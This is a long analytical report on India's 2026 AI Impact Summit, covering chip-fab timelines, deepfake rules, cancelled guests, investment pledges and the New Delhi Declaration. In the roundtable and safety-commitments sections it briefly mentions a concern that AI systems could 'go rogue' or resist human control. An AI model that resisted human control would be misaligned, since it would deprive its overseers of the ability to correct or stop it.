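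PSMC is right about the usual order, but Tata's reply is hard to reconcile with its holding company's annual report. Tata had planned to start commercial production by the end of 2026, but Vaishnaw told reporters in July that it would start in mid-2028. In September he said he expected the first Dholera wafer in 2028 and had left a nail empty for it on his office wall, according to Hindustan Times' *'India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028'* (2026).

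Tata has meanwhile been lining up suppliers for its Dholera fab. Fujifilm plans to invest about 7 billion rupees (roughly $73 million) in a materials plant at Dholera, and Sumitomo Chemical will supply chemicals. Nexperia is preparing to have some of its power-control chips made at the fab. These are much simpler than AI chips and suit a plant that starts with mature technology. ANI reported on 3 December that construction was at an advanced stage and that Tata considered the fab on track (Webindia123, *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab*, 2026).

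Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* that the use of "decades-old" technology showed how far India still had to go to build a chip industry from scratch.

The dates support that view. If Dholera opens in mid-2028 and starts with older nodes, India will have at most two and a half years to get from 28 nm to 7 nm by the end of 2030, which took TSMC about seven years. The most advanced process in PSMC's agreement with Tata is 28 nm, so to move beyond that India will also need another partner, and either a new fab or a major refit of the Dholera plant.

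A latecomer to chipmaking can sometimes skip steps. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is using IBM's research to go straight to 2 nm and had working test transistors within three years. India could try something similar, which would make the meeting with Krishna more important. But Japan already had many of the world's best makers of chip equipment and materials, while India is only now trying to attract them. In July the Indian government approved a further 1.28 trillion rupees (about $13.3 billion) of subsidies for chip design, equipment and supply chains.

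India's main strength in chips for now is design. According to Storyboard18, Vaishnaw told Moneycontrol that engineers in India were working on complex chips for Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD, and that 24 Indian start-ups were designing their own. Design companies can have their chips made abroad, so an Indian company could own the design of an advanced AI chip well before India could manufacture one.

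Vaishnaw repeated the 2032 target on 27 January, less than a week after Davos, according to LexisNexis' *Government aims to make 3-nanometre chips by 2032* (2026). He has not said whether the dates refer to a laboratory demonstration, a pilot line or commercial production. A demonstration of 7 nm chips by 2030 is conceivable with enough help from IBM, but commercial production by then looks very unlikely.

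### Joel Kaplan and the deepfake rules

Kaplan, who was a White House official under George W. Bush, does much the same job at Meta as Lehane does at OpenAI. According to the government's summary, he and Vaishnaw discussed how to protect social media users from deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and Meta briefed the minister on its efforts. The summary mentions no new commitment from Meta.

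When Kaplan met Vaishnaw, MeitY had not yet settled its rules on labelling AI-generated content. The draft, published in October 2025, required platforms to add a label covering at least 10 per cent of an image or video, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. As the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Meta had more at stake than most companies and a good reason to talk to Vaishnaw.

MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February, during the summit. The ministry made them under the existing Information Technology Act, so parliament did not need to pass a new law.

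| Subject | Before | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on realistic AI-generated content | no general requirement | clear and prominent, with no minimum size |
| Checks on uploads | no general requirement | large platforms must ask users whether content is AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answer |
| Removal after a court or government order | within 36 hours | within 3 hours |
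| Removal of intimate images, including deepfakes, after a complaint | within 24 hours | within 2 hours |

Meta and its competitors got some of what they might have wanted. The ministry dropped the requirement to cover a tenth of every AI-generated picture with a label, which would have been ugly, but the new deadlines are far stricter than the old ones. Kaplan may have influenced the final text, but the ministry had also consulted the industry publicly for months, and the official account of his meeting is too brief to show what he asked for.

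A short deadline makes the most sense for intimate deepfakes, which can spread widely in a day and do lasting harm to the person shown. It is riskier for political content, because three hours leaves a platform little time to consider whether an order is lawful or a video is satire. Removing the video will often be the company's safest choice.

The duty to check uploads applies the techno-legal approach, and its weakness is the technology. Meta has labelled AI-generated images on its platforms since 2024, largely by looking for hidden markers that image-generation software leaves in the file. That works when the software adds a marker and nobody removes it. Taking a screenshot can remove the marker, and someone who wants to deceive people is unlikely to declare that a video is fake. Meta can also do little about deepfakes in private WhatsApp chats, because encryption prevents it from reading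 them.

Meta's most prominent representative in New Delhi was Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, who worked more on building models than on moderating users' posts. None of the seven guests the IT secretary named in December was from IBM, and the accounts of Krishna's meeting in Davos do not indicate that Vaishnaw pressed him to attend.

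## Announced guests who did not come: Jensen Huang and Bill Gates

India announced Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates as guests, but Huang cancelled two days before the summit opened and Gates cancelled on the morning of his speech. The public confirmations of Huang's attendance had come from the Indian side, whereas Gates's own foundation had confirmed his attendance that same week.

### Huang's place on the guest lists

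On 31 October 2025, *Nvidia CEO to attend India AI summit in Feb* (Sharma, 2025) reported that a senior MeitY official had confirmed Huang would attend the summit, then planned as a two-day event on 19 and 20 February. Nvidia had recently become the first company worth $5 trillion, so his name was good publicity for the summit.

Officials were less definite over the next few months. Krishnan left Huang out of the seven confirmations he announced in December, and PTI's unnamed sources said only that they expected him. TelecomLive's *Qualcomm’s Amon, Nvidia’s Huang to attend AI Impact Summit; 50,000 visitors likely* (2026) reported an interview in which Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, said the ministry had confirmations from "almost all the major tech leaders". But he said only "we expect" when speaking of Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai, so he probably did not have a firm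 acceptance from Huang.

By February Huang was a headline guest again. Business Today listed him first on 10 February. The summit's official website listed him as confirmed until late on Friday 13 February, according to Dhanam's *In setback for India AI summit, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls out*. He was due to give a keynote, and to meet the media on 17 February. Nvidia confirmed on Saturday 14 February that he was not coming, according to an agency report in Free Press Journal, *'He Is Unable To Travel To India At This Time'* (2026).

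Nvidia first cited "unforeseen circumstances" and said that Jay Puri, an executive vice president, would lead a senior delegation in Huang's place, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels India AI Summit Visit*. During the summit, Vishal Dhupar, the company's managing director for South Asia, said, "Jensen has travelled for three straight weeks, he caught a bug", according to NDTV's *Caught A Bug After Weeks Of Travel*.

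When asked about the absences on 17 February, Vaishnaw called attendance a personal choice and declined to comment on it. He then said Huang had contacted the organisers about "something really unavoidable" and was sending a senior executive.

The three explanations are compatible. Illness is plausible because Huang would have had to be in New Delhi within three days of cancelling. His own company is the only source for the illness, but nothing in the public record contradicts it.

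### Huang and Vaishnaw at Davos

Huang spoke in Davos on Wednesday 21 January, the day after Vaishnaw's panel, and said the world was "a few hundred billion dollars" into an infrastructure programme that would need trillions more, according to *Davos 2026: Nvidia boss sees ‘trillions’ in AI spending ahead*. There is no public record of the two men meeting. Vaishnaw told Moneycontrol about meeting chipmakers in general. He usually publicised his meetings with well-known executives, so he would probably have publicised a formal meeting with Huang. They may still have spoken informally.

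Vaishnaw had already met Dhupar and other Nvidia executives in New Delhi on 8 January to discuss developing a sovereign GPU and making the DGX Spark, a compact AI computer, in India, Storyboard18 reported. Vaishnaw said the computer could run models of up to 200 billion parameters without an internet connection and would suit railways, shipping and remote areas, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets NVIDIA team on sovereign GPUs* (2026).

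By the summit, an Indian company, Netweb, was offering a version of the DGX Spark made in India, according to Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*. That long account of Nvidia's Indian projects does not include the other idea, a sovereign GPU. This is unsurprising, because assembling a computer around an imported chip is much easier than designing a rival chip, and Nvidia has little reason to help create a competitor.

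### What Nvidia announced without him

Nvidia, represented by Puri's delegation, held almost 15 sessions at Bharat Mandapam, according to *NVIDIA’s India AI Impact Summit pre-brief maps a five-layer stack* (Shrikanth G, 2026).

| Indian partner | Project | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta, a data centre and cloud company | a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, mainly in Greater Noida, near Delhi | 20,736 GPUs; more than $2 billion |
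| Larsen & Toubro (L&T), an engineering group | data centres in Chennai and Mumbai | 30 MW and 40 MW |
| E2E Networks, a cloud company | a Blackwell cluster in L&T's Chennai data centre | none |
| Netweb, a computer maker | Nvidia-based supercomputing systems made in India | none |
| ANRF, the public research funder | free software for institutions with ANRF grants, plus mentoring and workshops | none |

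Yotta's cluster is the largest of these with a published GPU count. It would have more than half as many GPUs as the national pool, which has 38,000, and they would be newer than many of the pool's. Yotta (2026) said in February that it expected the cluster to go live by August.

The L&T project is less far along than its description suggests. The two sites with published figures total 70 MW, or 7 per cent of a gigawatt, although Puri and Computer Weekly's *Nvidia backs India’s sovereign AI push with gigawatt-scale infrastructure* both described the project as "gigawatt-scale". The 70 MW already includes the capacity for E2E's cluster, which will be inside one of the two sites.

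Most of these projects are sales for Nvidia. Yotta is investing the $2 billion, and much of it will presumably go to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia also seems to be Yotta's customer, because Yotta announced a four-year agreement with Nvidia, worth more than $1 billion, to set up a cluster for Nvidia's own cloud service inside the new one. The agreement makes the project less risky for Yotta, but it may leave fewer of the chips for Indian start-ups.

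Companies negotiate agreements of this size over months, so these did not depend on Huang's trip. On 17 February, the day before Yotta's announcement, Vaishnaw had already told reporters that Nvidia was working with Indian companies on "very large investments in AI infrastructure". India mostly lost attention, along with the chance for Modi and Vaishnaw to press Huang in person about making more advanced products in India.

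Nvidia worked with several Indian model builders. Sarvam AI trained models of 3, 30 and 100 billion parameters from scratch, and BharatGen, a government-backed project, built one of 17 billion. Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, developed one of 8 billion for Indian languages and dialects. Vaishnaw was right at Davos that India had a collection of fairly small models, but three of these five fell below the range he gave, 20 to 50 billion parameters, and Sarvam's largest was twice its upper limit.

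These models are less independent of foreign suppliers than the word "sovereign" implies. Sarvam trained its models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, using Nvidia's software. It can keep running the finished models whatever Nvidia decides, but it will need more chips to train new ones. Some Indian organisations also depend on Nvidia's models, though these are open, like Google's Gemma. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the payment system UPI, was exploring a financial model based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.

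### Gates and the foundation's confirmation

Gates had been the first name on Krishnan's December list. Like Huang, he was in Davos in January and spoke there on the 21st, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *Bill Gates’ foundation says sudden withdrawal was ‘to ensure the focus remains* (2026).

Gates's attendance came into doubt after the US Department of Justice released emails a few weeks before the summit. They showed that staff of Gates's charity, the Gates Foundation, had been in contact with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. *Bill Gates pulls out of India’s AI summit at the last minute* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the emails suggested Gates and Epstein had taken part in meetings about Gates's charitable plans after Epstein's release from prison. Gates has said that their dealings were limited to his charitable work and that meeting Epstein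 was an error of judgment.

On Tuesday 17 February, Priyanka Chaturvedi, an Indian opposition politician, posted screenshots showing that the summit's website no longer listed Gates among its key attendees. She praised MeitY for removing him, according to AI Magazine's *What's the Aim of the AI Impact Summit and Who's Attending?* (2026). The Gates Foundation said he would still come. Angelo (2026) dates this statement to that Tuesday and AI Magazine dates it to the Wednesday, possibly because the foundation repeated it.

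The foundation reversed itself on Thursday morning, hours before the speech. In a statement quoted by The Wire, it said Gates would not give his keynote, a decision made "after careful consideration" and to keep the focus on the summit's "key priorities". It also said it remained committed to its work in India.

The statement did not mention Epstein, but it is hard to see what else would have distracted from the summit's priorities. It is less clear who first wanted Gates to stay away. The foundation told Fortune that he made the decision, but the website change suggests that the organisers may have had doubts two days earlier, or at least wanted to give him less prominence. There is no public evidence that they asked him to withdraw.

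Ankur Vora, who runs the foundation's Africa and India offices, gave a 15-minute keynote that morning. He argued that people would choose how AI affected society, and concentrated on health care, education and farming, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Ankur Vora* (2026). Like Nvidia, the foundation went ahead with its plans for India without its most famous representative. Informist's *Gates Foundation to launch 'Advantage India for AI' to aid social good* (2026) reported that Vora also announced "Advantage India for AI", an initiative to bring together innovators and philanthropists from India and the rest of the Global South.

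Gates's case shows more clearly than Huang's that a confirmed guest may not come. Only the host had said Huang would attend, but both the host and Gates's own foundation had confirmed Gates, the foundation no more than two days before he withdrew. Hassabis's post from Davos was the same kind of evidence as the foundation's confirmation, and it came four weeks before the summit, which left much more time for plans to change.

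### The other names of 29 December

Krishnan had listed seven executives as confirmed, including Gates. At least five of them came, but Gates did not. A smaller share of the three guests PTI had described as "widely expected" came.

| Executive | Status on 29 December | Attended? | Role at the summit, or the company's representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | confirmed | yes | keynotes and Modi's roundtable |
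| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | confirmed | yes | keynote and Modi's roundtable |
| Shantanu Narayen, Adobe | confirmed | yes | conversation on stage, 19 February |
| Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm | confirmed | yes | keynote, 20 February |
| Raj Subramaniam, FedEx | confirmed | yes | keynote, 19 February |
| Bill Gates, Gates Foundation | confirmed | no | Ankur Vora gave a keynote |
| Marc Benioff, Salesforce | confirmed | not established | Arundhati Bhattacharya joined a panel |
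| Sam Altman, OpenAI | expected | yes | keynote and Modi's roundtable |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | expected | no | Jay Puri led the delegation |
| Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | expected | not established | Santhosh Viswanathan was on the guest list |

Narayen appeared with Sunil Bharti Mittal, founder of the Indian conglomerate Bharti Enterprises, according to Editorji's *AI integral to networks, India well positioned to lead with open standards* (2026). He also used the visit to promote Adobe's plans to teach AI skills to millions of Indian students (Lokmat Times, *Expanding AI creativity for millions of students across India*, 2026).

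Subramaniam spoke about AI in logistics and called it "the next industrial system", according to IANS's *Global CEOs emphasise autonomy, mass empowerment in AI ecosystem* (2026). Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rajesh Subramanian* (2026) spells his name differently, so he is easy to miss in the records.

Amon brought the largest published sum of the three. Qualcomm (2026) announced it would invest up to $150 million in Indian start-ups, particularly those using AI in cars, robots, phones and other connected devices, but published no minimum or deadline. Amon gave his talk on the summit's last scheduled day, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), and met Modi the same day. PMIndia (2026) reports that they discussed working together on chip manufacturing. Qualcomm could become a customer for an Indian fab, though its main phone processors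 need far more advanced technology than the Dholera plant will start with.

Benioff is the only one of the seven whose attendance is uncertain. Bhattacharya, whom the February press lists named instead of him, appeared on a panel about whether AI agents would disrupt business software, according to Digital India's *Industry Leaders Discuss Impact of AI Agents on SaaS and Enterprise Services*. There seem to be no reports that Benioff spoke in New Delhi or that he cancelled. He probably did not go, since the press would normally have covered an appearance by someone so well known.

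The evidence on Tan is similar. Two days before the opening, ETV Bharat listed Intel's India head, but not Tan, among the confirmed guests. If neither Tan nor Benioff came, five of the seven guests Krishnan called confirmed attended, compared with one of the three PTI called expected. Ten people are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference between "confirmed" and "expected" in PTI's article was worth taking seriously.

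## What the summit produced and how the courting of companies was judged

### The executives' day

The main day for the guests who did come to New Delhi was Thursday 19 February. The schedule was so full that Pichai and Altman had only five to 12 minutes each on stage, according to The News' *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints*. They and other executives also met Modi at a separate CEO Roundtable.

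The Prime Minister's Office scheduled the roundtable for 5:30 p.m., after the Leaders' Plenary at noon. The plenary was for heads of state, ministers and international institutions. South Asian Herald's *From Data Sovereignty to Ethics, India Outlines Global AI Governance Vision* (2026) reports that technology founders and industry chiefs were in the audience when Modi addressed it. The official programme, however, did not list executives among the participants. Digital Watch filed its transcript of the roundtable as the plenary's "afternoon session", so readers can easily mistake the executives for plenary speakers.

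At the roundtable Vaishnaw called on the AI laboratories first, and later on chipmakers, cybersecurity firms, Indian conglomerates and investors. He pressed some of them in front of Modi. Jeetu Patel of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, mentioned his company's factories in India but did not name the government's manufacturing campaign. "You didn't touch Make in India, though", Vaishnaw told him, and Patel said Cisco was very committed to it. Vaishnaw asked Hemant Taneja of the investment firm General Catalyst to share his investment plans, and Taneja promised about $5 billion for Indian start-ups over five years.

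Brad Smith of Microsoft asked Modi to help keep technology services moving across borders while countries protect their digital sovereignty. Roy Jakobs of Philips, which makes medical equipment, wanted India to make more of its data available for research and product development. Sanjay Mehrotra of the chipmaker Micron praised a new two-year limit on negotiating some tax agreements, which makes companies' tax bills more predictable.

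A few speakers raised the dangers of AI. Nikesh Arora of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks warned that systems could "go rogue" unless developers built in kill switches. Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley Park summit as British prime minister, joked that he could not offer to invest a billion dollars. He asked the companies to develop AI safely and keep talking to governments, which would discuss governance "at the appropriate moment".

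Modi later wrote that the discussions had focused on "scaling AI responsibly", global collaboration and growth (Prime Minister's Office of India, *PM highlights global commitment to responsible AI at CEO Roundtable*, 2026). Much more of the transcript was about growth and investment than about responsibility.

### More than $250 billion in pledges

At the closing press conference on 20 February, Vaishnaw said India had received pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion for venture capital and "deep tech" (companies built on new science or engineering). He said "the numbers are important", but he cared more about the world's confidence in India's role (Lokmat Times, *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure*, 2026).

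The largest published commitments include several that companies had made months before.

| Investor | Sum | Period | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion | seven years | at the summit |
| Adani Group | $100 billion | by 2035 | around the summit |
| Amazon | $35 billion | by 2030 | before the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | four years | December 2025 |
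| Google | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | October 2025 |
| General Catalyst | about $5 billion | five years | at the summit |

Reliance and Adani account for $210 billion, or 84 per cent, of a $250 billion total. Nolan also thought Indian conglomerates probably made up a large part of it. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) lists the three American companies' older commitments, which add up to $67.5 billion, close to the nearly $70 billion Vaishnaw mentioned in January. Adding Reliance and Adani brings the sum to $277.5 billion before any smaller infrastructure pledges. This exceeds the $250 billion total, so Vaishnaw may have counted only part of the older money. That would make sense for Amazon, since its $35 billion is for its whole Indian business.

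Some of the new investment may also overlap with earlier plans. AdaniConneX is one of Google's partners in the Visakhapatnam AI hub, so spending there could appear in both Adani's and Google's totals. Reliance could use its $110 billion to pay for data centres it was already planning.

The pledges also cover different periods. Nolan reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, they would spend about $51 billion in that time, leaving other investors to supply the remaining $149 billion. Large projects usually start slowly, so the conglomerates' share could be smaller. NBC News compared their combined $210 billion with the more than $630 billion that American technology giants expected to spend in 2026 alone. On an even schedule, the two Indian groups would spend about $26 billion a year, or about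 4 per cent of the American figure.

Including past commitments or unconfirmed figures can inflate the totals further. Digital Watch's summary of the roundtable lists about $11 billion in commitments from three venture capital firms: $5 billion each from General Catalyst and Khosla Ventures, and nearly $1 billion from Lightspeed. In the transcript, Vinod Khosla gives no figure, and Lightspeed's Ravi Mhatre says his firm committed its money over the previous 17 years. Of the three, only General Catalyst's $5 billion was a new pledge with a published sum.

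Some smaller deals were firmer. Blackstone, an American investment company, led a $600 million equity investment in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud start-up. That is far smaller than Adani's $100 billion, but it has a named buyer, a named company and an agreed price.

### Microsoft's $50 billion

Microsoft's largest figure covered countries across the Global South, including India. Smith and Crampton wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that the company was "on pace" to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to these countries. The money would pay for data centres and internet access, training, work on under-represented languages, local projects and research into how AI spreads.

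"On pace" suggests that Microsoft was projecting from spending already under way, and its own figures support that reading. In its previous financial year, Microsoft spent more than $8 billion on data centres serving the Global South and more than $2 billion on technology and skills programmes there. At that rate, it would reach $50 billion in about five years. The $2 billion includes donated technology and product discounts, which cost Microsoft less than the same amount in cash.

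Smith said the $50 billion includes the $17.5 billion for India that Microsoft had announced in December (Deccan Herald, *Microsoft to invest $50 bn on AI infra in Global South*, 2026). India would receive 35 per cent of the total, leaving $32.5 billion for other countries. Business Report (2026), a South African publication, called the plan significant and necessary but "still insufficient on its own".

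### A declaration that nearly everyone could sign

The main result of the governments' work was the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. On 20 February Vaishnaw said that 70 countries had signed and that he expected more than 80 by the end of the next day, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). The government published the declaration late on Saturday 21 February with 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations. Three days later the total reached 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

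India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The American and British governments had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, so their endorsement of this one was a real achievement. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called it a "diplomatic victory".

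But the Declaration commits the governments that endorsed it to very little. It is not binding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Under each of the summit's seven themes, the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a platform, a set of principles or a handbook. One of these is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to AI resources. Vaishnaw told reporters that the goal of democratising AI resources "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The governments did accept that goal, but none promised to share chips, data or money.

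In the passage on safety, titled "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that any country can adapt. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the Declaration. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments had warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

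The reference to industry-led measures suits the companies, but the executives did not secure it at the roundtable. Nine days earlier, on 10 February, officials in Brussels sent EU governments a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its safety passage is identical to the final one, and the rest is nearly identical. If companies influenced the wording, they did so before the summit. The last days of negotiation seem to have been mainly about who would sign.

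Officials defended the voluntary approach as a way to encourage cooperation and bring in more countries, particularly developing ones, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision*. The list of endorsers supports their argument, since the American delegation rejected centralised control of AI that same week and would almost certainly have refused to sign anything stricter.

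### Two promises from the companies

Leading foreign and Indian AI companies endorsed a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The statistics should inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

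Both could be useful to India, but they are fairly easy for companies to accept. Anthropic was already publishing usage statistics, and better performance in Indian languages helps every supplier win Indian customers.

Amlan Mohanty of the think tank Carnegie India, who advises the government on AI policy, told NBC News that the summit took "a very expansive view of what safety means". In his view, safety included having enough data on jobs and the economy to make good policy. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained to Fortune that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up in the corridors but not in the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

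Mohanty is right that job losses are serious for a country with millions of IT workers. But usage statistics would not help a government find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack or resist human control. According to Digital India (2026), the summit did include a session on international safety coordination with ministers and AI safety experts on 20 February. Brakel's complaint is therefore about what governments and companies agreed to, and the texts support it.

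### Whether companies had parity with governments

Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy, published two critical essays around the start of the summit. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, wrote that the event's structure gave multinational corporations "parity with sovereign governments". Gupta, who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, pointed to the CEO Roundtable and the Leaders' Plenary. Labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable event, such as a "Civil Society Plenary" with access to heads of state.

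He also counted who organised the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies were involved in about 40 per cent, and multinational companies and industry associations in another 35 per cent. That left about 200 events for everyone else. Civil society therefore had a place in the programme, but not on the main day, when the most powerful guests attended.

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made a similar point after attending. She welcomed that the summit, unlike earlier ones, was not invitation-only, but criticised it for excluding civil society groups from the main discussions on the day the chief executives were there. She said this on the summit's only all-women panel. It was held in the last session of the last day, "in a far-off room", according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*.

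"Parity" overstates the companies' standing. Only governments and international organisations endorsed the Declaration, and the plenary was for them. Each executive had a few minutes at the roundtable, and many used the time mainly to praise Modi. But Gupta was right that companies could discuss rules directly with the government while other groups could not. For example, no patients' or privacy group was there to respond when Jakobs asked for wider access to India's data.

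### Whether it was a trade fair

Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argued that both France and India had run their summits as "trade events" aimed mainly at private investment in domestic AI projects. He accepted that the New Delhi summit was already a big success by that standard. But he had hoped the series would become more like the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate and build on earlier commitments. He also thought India could have led an alliance of middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, to share resources and depend less on those two.

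Some policymakers who attended told Fortune that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. The roundtable transcript supports their impression, since the minister in charge was openly collecting investment promises. Perrigo (2026) noted that governments originally designed these summits to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI.

On 18 February, before the Declaration came out, Sinha wrote that he doubted it would lead to real leadership on global governance, and its text gives little reason to think otherwise. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains. That may help India's chip industry, but it is very different from the alliance Sinha had in mind.

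His description of the summit as a way of raising money from big foreign technology companies fits the pledges less well. Most of the new money came from Reliance and Adani, which did not need persuading in Davos to invest in India. The foreign companies had made their largest commitments before the summit.

### The case for courting companies

Sunak said he had invited executives to the Bletchley Park summit because the private sector was developing most AI technology. He said the companies in the room would spend 20 times as much on AI that year as the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project. A government that wants safety tests or usage data from the leading laboratories has to talk to the executives who run them.

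Poorer countries also need the companies' money, according to Smith and Crampton. They found it hard to imagine meeting the Global South's needs for data centres, internet connections and electricity without foreign investment. Microsoft gains from that argument, but few poor countries could pay for this infrastructure themselves. India is unusual because its own conglomerates can promise $210 billion. It depends on foreign companies more for advanced chips and the most capable models than for capital.

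Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI warned about that dependence in his keynote, saying that every organisation that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He was also promoting his own company's open models, but Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June, on American orders, supported his warning.

Some analysts thought India was managing its dependence sensibly. GMF's *Going Big on Applied AI* described a model of "managed interdependence", in which foreign firms adapt to India's wish for control by working with local partners or offering cloud services under tighter national control. It left open whether this would bring real technological sovereignty. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* objected that India had sought investment from the same large technology companies it had criticised.

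The case for inviting companies is strong, but it does not address Gupta's complaint, because Modi could have met trade unions and rights groups on the same day without losing any investment.

### How the government replied

Vaishnaw and MeitY do not appear to have directly answered the charge of parity. At the closing press conference, Vaishnaw called the summit a grand success, with more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition and "practically every major AI player" taking part, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). He also said many start-ups had been able to show their work. In *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI*, Modi (2026) called the summit the largest and "most democratised" of its kind, and mentioned the thousands of young people in the exhibition halls.

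The summit was open to the public, whereas Bletchley Park had only a small group of guests. But the critics were asking who could speak to the leaders, and visiting a stall gave a student no influence on policy. Attendees told NBC News that the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy.

The government's stronger defense is that the companies agreed to share usage data, which even Sinha thought could be valuable to policymakers in India and elsewhere. Reema Bhattacharya of the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft said of the Indian government, "They've achieved what they wanted to achieve." She also distinguished between claiming to be the leader of the Global South and coming across as one.

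### The pledges and the Declaration since February

By late 2026, projects with a named site had made the clearest progress. Google had started building in Visakhapatnam, and Tata's data centre business had land in Hyderabad. Reliance's seven-year plan runs to 2032 and Adani's programme to 2035, so a few months of spending would be little evidence of whether either will reach its total.

The Declaration gained only one more endorser after 24 February, according to the ministry's current list. India has since moved beyond the voluntary approach it promoted in New Delhi. In October, Vaishnaw called for an AI law.

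Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Deccan Herald's opinion article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (2026) argued that Swiss neutrality could make bolder agreements between governments possible. But the Swiss will face the same choice over the text, because the United States, which signed India's, would probably not sign one with stricter commitments.
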